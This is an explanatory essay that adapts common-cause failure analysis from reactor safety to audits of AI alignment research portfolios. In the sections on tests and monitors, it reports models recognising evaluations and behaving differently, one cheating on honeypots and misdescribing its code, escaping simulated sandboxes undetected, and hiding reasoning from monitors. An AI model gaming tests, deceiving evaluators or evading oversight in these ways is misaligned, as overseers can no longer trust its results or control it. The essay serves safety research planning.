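# Common-cause failure analysis applied to portfolios of AI alignment research

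## What a common-cause failure is and why it matters to research funders

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes two or more components fail within the period that matters. The term comes from safety engineering. Designers of reactors and aircraft often fit several pumps, valves or sensors to do a job that one could do alone, so that the job still gets done when one breaks. The spares are of little use if whatever breaks one also breaks the others. Common-cause failure analysis is a set of methods for finding such causes, estimating how likely they are and choosing defences against them.

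People who fund research on AI alignment face a similar problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes alignment research as work on techniques that keep AI systems from causing harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines a misaligned AI as one whose behaviour does not match the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Nobody yet knows which techniques will work on more capable systems, so funders can back several lines of work at once. A research bet is one such line, funded in the hope that it yields a technique that works when needed. A portfolio is the set of bets under audit, together with the rule for what counts as overall success. The rule has to be explicit because one plan may need only one working technique, while another needs two that work side by side. Joint failure means that every bet fails, or that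 enough of them fail for the portfolio to fail by its rule.

An audit of such a portfolio asks whether the bets would fail for the same reason.

### Redundancy and the product rule

Redundancy means having more protections than the job requires. The case for it rests on the product rule of probability: the chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. Dung and Mai give an example. A single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. Now take ten techniques, each with a failure probability of 0.1, any one of which is enough to keep the system safe. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If each fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1, which is no better than using one of the ten alone and ten times worse than using the single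 technique with a 0.01 chance of failure.

Two events A and B are independent when P(AB) = P(A)P(B), where P(AB) is the probability that both occur, and dependent otherwise. In either case, P(AB) = P(A)P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. Suppose two protections each fail with probability 0.1. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. If the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail with probability 0.05, which is five times higher, even though each protection is as reliable on its own as before. Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. For example, two research bets that rest on opposite guesses about how developers will build future AI systems would tend not to fail together.

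Even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk of joint failure. Suppose the ten protections above fail independently except for one event, with a probability of one in a thousand, that defeats all of them. The chance of joint failure is then about 0.001, ten million times the answer from the product rule, and an eleventh protection exposed to the same event would barely change it. Zio (2025), in lecture notes on dependent failures, warns that leaving them out grossly underestimates risk. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that in most nuclear plant risk studies completed shortly before it, common-cause failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage.

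### Root causes and coupling factors

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel passes a set point, letting fluid out before the vessel bursts. If a vessel has two relief valves, either of which could handle the job alone, a technician might set both using the same written calibration procedure. If that procedure gives too high a pressure, neither valve will open in time when the pressure rises. Failures of this kind are common enough to study, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* deals entirely with common-cause failures of safety and relief valves.

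A root cause is the most basic reason for a failure, the one whose correction would prevent a recurrence. Here it is the wrong figure in the procedure. Both valves failed because the technician used the same procedure on each. That shared procedure is the coupling factor, a feature that several components have in common and that exposes them to the same root cause. If the procedure had been for one valve alone, only that valve would have failed.

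The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a standard guidebook, sorts root causes into four types: inherent hardware faults, human errors, stresses from inside the plant, and stresses from outside it. It also describes three broad kinds of "coupling mechanism". Components may share equipment or inputs, a location, or the people and procedures involved in their design, installation or maintenance. In the valve example, both the root cause and the coupling are human.

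Separating the two ideas gives the plant's owner two remedies. The owner can check the procedure and correct it, or have a different person set the second valve from a different source, which leaves the error in place but limits the damage to one valve. The second remedy works even if nobody finds the error, which makes it attractive in research, where the reason a technique will fail is often unknown until it fails.

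The same analysis applies to two well-known alignment techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and Dung and Mai note that it relies on raters being able to recognise good performance. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the system the judge picks. If people turn out to be unable to judge the work of very capable systems, both techniques could fail. That inability would be the root cause, and the reliance on human judgement would be the coupling factor. The coupling is probably partial, because debate is designed to make the judge's task easier and so might still work in some cases where people can't rate outputs reliably.

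Improving each component does not necessarily reduce the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose each of two relief valves fails once in a hundred demands, and one tenth of those failures come from causes that disable both. Both valves then fail together about 1.08 times in a thousand demands. Now suppose better manufacturing cuts the failures specific to each valve by a factor of ten but does not change the calibration procedure they share. Each valve now fails about 1.9 times in a thousand, a fivefold improvement, but both still fail together about once in a thousand. The common share of each valve's failures has risen from a tenth to more than half. A funder who helps every team work more carefully, without changing what the teams have in common, may get a similar result.

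### Common-mode failures and cascades

Early papers, such as Apostolakis's *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (1975), often used "common mode" for what engineers now call "common cause". In stricter modern usage, a mode is the way a thing fails, and components have a common-mode failure when one cause makes them fail in the same way. A fire that jams one valve shut and another open is a common cause with two modes. Two valves can also fail in the same mode without a common cause, as when one sticks shut from rust and the other from a bent stem. For research bets, the cause matters because failures that look unrelated can share one. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI, for example, could leave one programme unfinished and another complete but designed for systems that nobody builds any more.

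A cascade is a different kind of dependence, in which the failure of one component causes the next to fail. Zio contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a common-cause failure, with the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, where each failure put more load on the components still working. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats cascades separately from common-cause failures because analysts can usually model the link between components directly. The research equivalent is a programme that plans to build on another programme's results. An auditor can record that link as an arrow from one programme to the other, and reserve common-cause methods for programmes that don't depend on each other's results.

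### Where the methods came from

According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the development of these methods, and the first guidance came from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Fleming had already described the beta-factor model in a 1974 report, *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, and he presented it as a conference paper in 1975. The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that make the whole group fail.

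Fleming also co-wrote the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidebook, NUREG/CR-4780. The first volume came out in 1988 and the second in January 1989, and a successor, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998. American nuclear risk assessments still rely mainly on models from that period. The 1988 guidebook divides the work into four stages: model how the system fails, identify the groups of components likely to fail together, fit probability models to those groups using records of past events, and calculate and interpret the result. An audit of research bets can follow the same order, though it will have far fewer past events to draw on.

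The guidebook uses "common-cause failure" only for dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not already written into the model. The IAEA therefore advises analysts to model specific mechanisms explicitly whenever they can. Its example is the Surry plant in Virginia, where three pumping lines supplied emergency feedwater, two with electric motors and one with a steam turbine. The different drives protected the supply against a loss of electricity, but steam leaking into the pumps could still disable all three, so the analysts modeled that mechanism explicitly. Likewise, a funder who knows that two teams depend on the same computing cluster should list the cluster by name and use the statistical models for shared causes that nobody has identified.

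### Defence in depth at AI laboratories

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai contrast it with what they call the unitary model of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable solution to the alignment problem. They think defence in depth is now the more prominent view, and the better one because no known technique is reliable enough alone.

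The laboratories' own documents support this claim. OpenAI wrote in its statement of principles, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." It cited aerospace and nuclear power as models and described layers that would all have to fail before an incident could occur. OpenAI organised *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". The protections include sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release. Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind also appeals to defence in depth, though in the context of human misuse of AI.

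Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely through sabotage. As this risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to rest on "some combination" of limits on what models can access, tests showing that they lack the ability, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

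The layers could still fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model that could do so might invalidate both the tests of its ability and the evidence about its propensities, so two of the four supports would fail for the same reason. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed OpenAI that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its models across most uses. This extra layer helps to the extent that whatever lets a model escape isolation does not also let it evade the monitor.

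Dung and Mai write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had focused on whether alignment techniques fail in the same ways. They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, with notable variation between them.

### Safeguards and research programmes

The laboratories' documents are mostly about safeguards that operate together on an AI system or inside a company. A research funder's portfolio is a set of research programmes that may or may not produce safeguards. The two are easy to confuse because they can share a name. "Interpretability", for instance, can mean a tool in use today or a decade of research aimed at a better one.

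A safeguard fails when it lets something harmful through on a particular occasion, whereas a research programme can fail by finding nothing, finishing too late, or producing a technique that costs too much for anyone to adopt. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for components that are out of action at the same time or within a short interval, since operators can repair a pump that breaks in March before another breaks in June. But two research programmes that collapse three years apart still leave the funder with nothing if both results were due by the same date.

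Techniques that do not combine well as safeguards can still belong in one portfolio. Dung and Mai observe that several methods fit easily into the way companies now train models, while others would require a different training process or a new kind of system. Methods that are hard to combine for this reason can still serve as reserves. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, it would help to have a training method ready that makes such resistance less likely, even if no one had used it before.

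Research programmes can also be independent of each other while their products share a weakness, or the reverse. Two teams on different continents, with separate money and staff, could build monitors with the same blind spot. One sponsor's bankruptcy could end two programmes that were developing unrelated techniques. An audit of a research portfolio has to check for both kinds of dependence. Auditors can use concepts from reactor engineering, but they should not expect the same precision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges a similar difficulty with safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. It treats them as an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

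Even rough judgements about dependence between projects can change which ones a funder should support. Dung and Mai argue that research effort should often go to techniques whose failures are less correlated with the rest, even when those techniques are more likely to fail. Suppose a funder needs only one success and already supports a project with a 0.5 chance of failing. One candidate for a second grant has a 0.4 chance of failing, but only in cases where the existing project also fails, so the chance that both fail is 0.4. Another candidate has a 0.6 chance of failing, independently of the existing project, so the chance that both fail is 0.3. The second candidate is the better choice, but a reviewer who scored the proposals separately would have picked the first.

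## Defining the portfolio and listing what its bets share

To choose between grants in this way, a funder has to know how many successes the plan needs and which projects would fail in the same cases. The first two steps of an audit provide this information. The auditor first defines the portfolio and diagrams the ways it could fail, then lists what the bets have in common.

### Boundary and time window

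A reactor analyst starts by deciding which equipment belongs to the system. The choice is not obvious at a site with two reactors, where an emergency diesel generator built for one may be able to power the other. Under *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts count a generator only if operators can connect it to the reactor under study. At one plant with five generators, analysts leave one out of their model of Unit 1 because it can supply only Unit 2.

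A funder can apply the same test to research that other people pay for. A company's in-house technique is a reserve for competitors only if the company would share it and it would work on their models.

The time window runs from now until someone needs the technique. Nobody knows that date, so an auditor may prefer to define the window by capability, for example "before any developer has AI systems that can do a month of research unsupervised". If progress speeds up, such a window closes early for every bet at once, so the auditor should write down the forecast of when it will close and list that forecast among the things the bets share.

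### What counts as a failed bet

A research bet can fail in four ways:

- The team produces no technique in time.
- The technique does not work on the systems that matter.
- The technique works, but developers do not adopt it.
- Developers adopt a technique that they wrongly believe to work.

Each kind of failure tends to have different shared causes. A funding collapse can prevent several teams from producing a technique, and a mistaken theory of how models learn can lead several teams to produce techniques that don't work. One company can block the adoption of many techniques by refusing to change its training process. A test that models can fool can make many bad techniques look good.

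False success, where a technique seems to work but doesn't, deserves particular attention because it hides the need for a reserve. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Without the light, they might have looked for the leak sooner. Similarly, developers who trust a technique because it passed its tests have no reason to switch to another.

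### Success criteria and fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the failure of the whole system and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the failure above them, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. The tree for the same three bets depends on what the plan needs.

```
One success is enough

Portfolio fails
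└── AND
    ├── Bet A fails
    ├── Bet B fails
    └── Bet C fails

Every bet must succeed

Portfolio fails
└── OR
    ├── Bet A fails
    ├── Bet B fails
    └── Bet C fails

Two of the three must succeed

Portfolio fails
└── AT LEAST 2 OF 3
    ├── Bet A fails
    ├── Bet B fails
    └── Bet C fails
```

Engineers summarise a tree by its cut sets. A cut set is a combination of events sufficient to make the whole system fail, and it is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The table below gives the minimal cut sets for each tree and the chance that the portfolio fails if each bet has a 0.7 chance of failing.

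| What the plan needs | Minimal cut sets | Chance of failure, independent bets | Chance of failure, bets that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | {A, B, C} | 0.343 | 0.7 |
| Two successes | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 0.784 | 0.7 |
| Three successes | {A}, {B}, {C} | 0.973 | 0.7 |

Three bets beat one only in the top row, where the bets are substitutes. Reactor designers get good results from systems that need two working components out of three because their components rarely fail. If each component fails with probability 0.01, the probability that two or more fail is about 0.0003. The advantage disappears once each component is more likely than not to fail, which may well be true of ambitious research bets.

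The last column shows that coupling helps when a plan needs every bet to succeed, because whatever makes one coupled bet succeed also makes the others succeed.

Most real plans mix the two arrangements. For example, a funder might back two methods of training a model to behave well and two methods of checking that the training worked, wanting at least one of each to succeed.

```
Portfolio fails
└── OR
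    ├── No training method works
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Training method A fails
    │       └── Training method B fails
    └── No checking method works
        └── AND
            ├── Checking method C fails
            └── Checking method D fails
```

If each bet independently has a 0.5 chance of failing, the portfolio fails with probability 0.44. If the two training methods always fail together, that probability rises to 0.63. But if training method A and checking method C always fail together, and everything else is independent, the probability falls to 0.38. An auditor with limited time should therefore look hardest for links between bets under the same AND gate.

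A tree in which one success is enough also assumes that developers can tell which technique works. Where that is doubtful, the auditor should put an OR gate at the top and add "developers rely on a technique that does not work" as a separate event beneath it. That event is a minimal cut set by itself, and funding a fourth or fifth bet does not remove it. Extra bets may make it more likely, because each new technique is another chance for one that does not work to pass the tests.

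### Known dependencies and the remainder

Step two begins with the dependencies that the auditor can name, which go into the fault tree. If programmes A and B both run on one computing cluster, for example, the auditor enters "cluster lost" under each of them. Let *a* and *b* stand for the failures peculiar to each programme and *s* for the loss of the cluster. If one success is enough, the portfolio fails when

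(*a* or *s*) and (*b* or *s*)

which simplifies to

*s*, or (*a* and *b*).

The minimal cut sets are {*s*} and {*a*, *b*}, so the loss of the cluster alone would defeat the portfolio. Other things both programmes need, such as a restricted dataset, a single company's permission to study its models, or one person's skills, would enter the tree in the same way.

The auditor then adds one more event to the tree, "A and B fail from an unlisted shared cause". The beta factor and similar parameters give that event a probability. Each cause should be either listed in the tree or covered by the parameter, but not both. An auditor who lists the cluster in the tree and also sets the parameter using past failures that include lost clusters has counted the same risk twice.

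### The screening checklist

Analysts find what components share by comparing them feature by feature. The NRC's 1998 guide, NUREG/CR-5485, lists eight features to check. The right-hand column below gives the research equivalent of each.

| Shared feature | In a plant | In a research portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two valves built from one drawing | Two bets that rest on the same theory of how AI systems learn |
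| Hardware | The same make of seal or circuit board | The same base model, or models with a common training lineage |
| Function | Two pumps that do the same job under the same conditions | Two techniques meant to catch the same behaviour in the same kind of system |
| Staff | One crew that installs, maintains or operates both | The same evaluators, advisers or grant reviewers |
| Procedures | One set of calibration instructions | The same benchmarks and test methods |
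| Interface | Connections to the same pipe or control system | The same form of access to a model, or the same developer deciding on adoption |
| Location | One room | The same funder, laboratory or computing cluster |
| Environment | The same heat, damp or vibration | The same forecast of how fast AI capabilities will grow |

A base model is the general-purpose model that researchers start from before further training, and its lineage includes any earlier models whose outputs went into its training data. Lineage matters for safeguards as well as for experiments. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical. If both agents descend from the same base model, they may have the same blind spots.

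A match on the checklist is only a reason to look further, because two bets can share a funder who is in no danger of withdrawing. The auditor still has to name a root cause that could act through the shared feature and say which of the four kinds of failure it would produce.

NUREG/CR-5485 sorts coupling factors into hardware, operations and environment. Hardware covers design, manufacture and installation. In 1998 the packing, which seals a pump's shaft against leaks, failed on auxiliary feedwater pumps at an American reactor that the NRC identifies only as PWR "2". Like Surry, the plant had both electric and steam-driven pumps, and the packing failed on both kinds.

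Operations covers staff, procedures and schedules. When the emergency feedwater pumps started at Three Mile Island, no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes because two valves, one on each line, were closed. Investigators thought staff had most likely closed both for a test two days earlier and not reopened them.

Environment covers conditions inside and outside the plant. The tsunami of March 2011 left only one of the thirteen emergency diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi able to supply power. Most of the generators used seawater for cooling, but three used air. The flood did not reach two of those three, but they could not supply power because it had reached their electrical panels.

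All three classes apply to research. A flaw in a widely used base model is a hardware factor, a shared benchmark is an operational one, and an unexpected jump in AI capabilities is an environmental one. Fukushima is a warning about claims of diversity, because its different cooling systems gave no protection against water in the switchgear.

### Forming component groups

A component group is a set of components judged likely to fail together because they share coupling factors. Under the nuclear guides, analysts put identical components that back each other up into one group. They may normally treat components of different design as independent, unless they contain an identical part. In that case, the analyst splits each component into its parts and groups the identical ones. For example, if an electric pump and a steam-driven pump have identical packing, the analyst would treat failures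 of their drives as independent and put their packing in one group.

In its newer guidance, the NRC recommends against explicitly modelling shared parts of this kind. Its records for 2006 to 2020 contain no event in which pump parts failed across different kinds of auxiliary feedwater pump, and it judges that modelling from such thin data would add more uncertainty than insight. Analysts should still note the possibility as an uncertainty. A research funder has less reason to leave shared parts out, because at this stage the audit produces only a list, not an estimate that poor data could distort. If two otherwise different techniques depend on the same tool for reading a model's internal states, the list should include that tool.

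Analysts must judge when two components are different enough to put in separate groups. The American standard for reactor risk studies requires them to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The NRC acknowledges that nobody has issued guidance on how to weigh these factors, and notes that components from different manufacturers can share a design. As a practical test, it proposes grouping redundant components if the analyst uses the same failure data for them. One plant's analysts had sorted diesel generators from two manufacturers into seven overlapping groups. Because they used one set of reliability figures for all the generators, the NRC would use a single group in each reactor's model.

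Funders have no comparable failure records, but they can ask whether their confidence in two bets rests on the same evidence. If they backed both because of one experiment, a failed replication would count against both.

Groups can also overlap. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes three components that share procedures, two of which also share a location. An analyst can ignore the shared location and form one group, or form a group of three and a group of two. The NRC prefers to keep each component in as few groups as possible, because overlapping groups can count the same failure twice. Shorthill and colleagues use a model that lets a component belong to several groups without double counting. Double counting is a problem only when someone calculates probabilities, so an auditor who is still listing groups should keep the overlaps.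 For example, if three bets use the same benchmark and two of them also use the same base model, the auditor should list a group of three and a group of two.

Shorthill and colleagues study software, which fails only when operating conditions trigger a hidden defect. Identical programs contain the same defects, but they fail together only if they meet the triggering conditions at the same time. Similarly, research bets that share a flawed assumption can all appear to work for years, until AI systems become capable enough that the assumption no longer holds.

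### Models that recognise a test

Shared test procedures are a pressing example, because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In its account of testing models before release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation, because a model that detects an evaluation may change its behaviour and make the results unreliable.

Suppose one team trains models to be honest, another trains them to accept being shut down, and a third trains them not to exploit errors in their instructions. The methods differ, but all three teams test them by putting the model in staged situations and watching what it does. A model that can recognise staged situations might behave well in all of them. Each team would then report success even if its method had failed, so a single cause could give the funder three false successes.

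Many models can now recognise when they may be under evaluation. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The NRC's remark about manufacturers also applies to model developers, since spreading bets across models from different developers offers little protection. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

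A model may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so these figures alone do not show that test results are wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, provides more direct evidence. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a change as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to mislead anyone comparing techniques.

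The post also shows how a false success can arise. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, and peralice briefly thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. An automated grader had flagged some runs that looked innocent, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

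Evaluators can also look for evidence in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Bets that rely on this evidence all depend on base models and training methods. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

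In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues observe that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A portfolio auditor should therefore list "models do not recognise our tests" and "written reasoning reveals what models are doing" as separate entries in the fault tree, since both are too well documented to leave among the unlisted causes.

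### The cause-defence matrix

After listing the causes, engineers compare them with the available defences in a cause-defence matrix. Each row is a cause that could defeat several components, and each column is a defence. The analyst marks each cell to show whether the defence is strong, weak or irrelevant against that cause. For the relief valves that a technician set from a faulty procedure, a fire wall between them would be irrelevant, but having a second technician set one valve from a different source would be a strong defence.

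A blank matrix for a research portfolio might look like this:

| Possible cause | Bets exposed | A bet on the opposite assumption | Separate evaluators | Tests drawn from real use | Separate funding | Evidence that the defence is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory of how models learn is wrong | | | | | | |
| The base models share an undiscovered flaw | | | | | | |
| Models recognise the tests | | | | | | |
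| Benchmark scores do not predict behaviour in use | | | | | | |
| Evaluators all make the same mistake | | | | | | |
| The funder withdraws | | | | | | |
| Capabilities grow faster than the forecast | | | | | | |

In the row for models that recognise the tests, separate evaluators would get a weak mark at best if they stage the same kinds of situation. Tests drawn from real use might get a better one, given that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task but seldom in the honeypots. Separate funding is irrelevant to this row. If no column gets a strong mark, every bet named in the row remains exposed, and the next grant would be better spent on addressing that exposure than on another technique that needs the same tests.

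### Common errors in the list

An auditor should write each shared assumption as a claim that could be false, then name the bets that need it to be true. An easy mistake is to list topics instead. A topic such as "monitoring" can't be false, so listing it doesn't show which bets would fail together.

Most grant databases would list monitors that read only a model's actions and monitors that read its written reasoning under the same heading, but the two depend on different assumptions. The first kind works only if harmful actions look different from harmless ones, and the second only if the model writes its plans down. AISI tested action-only monitors by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with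 less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI used a version without its usual safeguards. The result counts against bets that assume harmful actions are recognisable, but it has no direct bearing on monitors that read reasoning. Bets under different headings can also share an assumption, as reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI debate do when both rely on human judges.

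Auditors also make the mistake of dropping a dependency because they assume a defence already deals with it. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi estimated the highest likely tsunami at about six metres, but the water that reached the site rose to more than twice that height. An analyst who had crossed flooding off the list because the plant had a tsunami defence would have removed the cause that mattered most. In a research portfolio, a funder might strike out "same evaluators" because of a promise that the evaluators will work separately. The dependency should stay on the list, with the promise recorded in the matrix as a defence and the last column left blank until someone has checked that the evaluators do not share test questions, graders or drafts.

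## A worked screening of seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai published such a list, which compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. It is small enough for an auditor to find the cut sets by hand and see which judgements the answer depends on. Their October 2025 preprint and the conference version published in July 2026 contain the same ratings.

They considered only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design, and set aside monitoring, safety tests and governance. Their conditions therefore omit a model's ability to recognise tests, although this could hide the failure of any technique that people check by testing.

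### The techniques

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings, with a second model learning to predict them.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI evaluator does some or all of the rating, following a written set of principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up performing better than its supervisor.
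- AI debate trains two systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behaviour.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, giving its degree of uncertainty, but would not pursue goals.
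- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weak AI systems can do. A new system learns from the combined result, and the person then uses it on parts of harder tasks.

These techniques are at different stages of development. Developers already use RLHF routinely. Weak-to-strong generalisation has worked in experiments on some tasks but not others, and Anthropic has since used its model Claude to look for better ways to train strong models with weak "teachers". But Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained by debate or iterated amplification, and Scientist AI would need a new training process from the start.

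### The conditions

Dung and Mai call their conditions "failure modes", though in engineering terms they are closer to causes.

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", which is whatever they give up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance.
- Capabilities: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models develop a strong tendency to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
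- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine techniques that use one system to train or monitor another.
- Emergent misalignment: training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Checking: judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: models carry over what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well only in situations like those they trained on.

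All seven are general conditions, which could affect techniques that work in different ways. Dung and Mai left out conditions specific to one narrow family of techniques. Debate, for instance, also works only if it is easier to persuade a judge of a truth than of a falsehood. Leaving out such conditions makes sense in a search for shared causes, but each technique therefore has more ways to fail than the ratings cover.

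### The ratings

In the table below, ✗ means Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable to the condition, ✓ means they judged it not vulnerable, and ? means they found the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capabilities | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
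| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Techniques with a cross in the same column can fail for different reasons. In the capabilities column, RLHF fails because people cannot rate work far beyond their own abilities. RLAIF fails because nobody had shown that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model in training, and a sudden jump between generations could create that gap. Debate could fail if the arguments became too hard for people to follow. Dung and Mai compare the human judge to a gorilla judging a debate between humans. A gradual rise in capabilities might therefore cause RLHF to fail but not RLAIF, and a single column cannot show that difference.

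Representation engineering gets five ticks that debate does not. It acts on a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to judge outputs, and Dung and Mai expect it to keep working on very capable systems. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, when a deceptive model might already be able to trick them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few crosses, but both have serious practical drawbacks. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task.

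The ratings are the reasoned judgement of two authors, who ran no experiments for the study and describe the analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain. They do not report rating the techniques separately and comparing answers, which would have given some idea of how much the results depend on the rater. A cross means only that the technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing under the condition, which could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

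The standard for a cross also seems to vary. Dung and Mai give debate a tick for deception because successful debate can expose a deceptive model. They write that a good enough feedback process might also prevent deception in weak-to-strong generalisation, yet they give that technique a cross. Some formal results support debate, but they rest on idealised assumptions.

### What the authors concluded

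Dung and Mai divide the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation need few resources and share almost all their weaknesses, mainly because they fit into the same standard training process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification need many resources but have fewer weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering need a moderate amount of resources and largely complement each other.

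They therefore think that relying on the cheap group alone carries high risk. They recommend research on adding debate to ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer. They also consider generalisation one of the most pressing research areas. They suggest that publicly funded programmes pursue the expensive techniques, since private laboratories fear falling behind. Of the two expensive techniques, they prefer Scientist AI because it does not depend on people labelling data and its performance has no obvious ceiling.

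### Where the table and the text disagree

The published table does not always match the reasoning around it. The preprint contains the same discrepancies.

| Technique and condition | Table | Analysis of each technique | Closing discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, deception | Not vulnerable | May be vulnerable | Potentially vulnerable |
| Iterated amplification, collusion | Not vulnerable | May be vulnerable | Not addressed |
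| Scientist AI, capabilities | Unclear | Vulnerable | Not addressed directly |
| Representation engineering, generalisation | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Both answers given |

Dung and Mai's discussion contradicts itself on representation engineering. They write in one place that generalisation is not a problem for the technique, and in another that it is a problem for every technique but one. They probably meant the cross in the table, since their detailed analysis calls generalisation a key concern.

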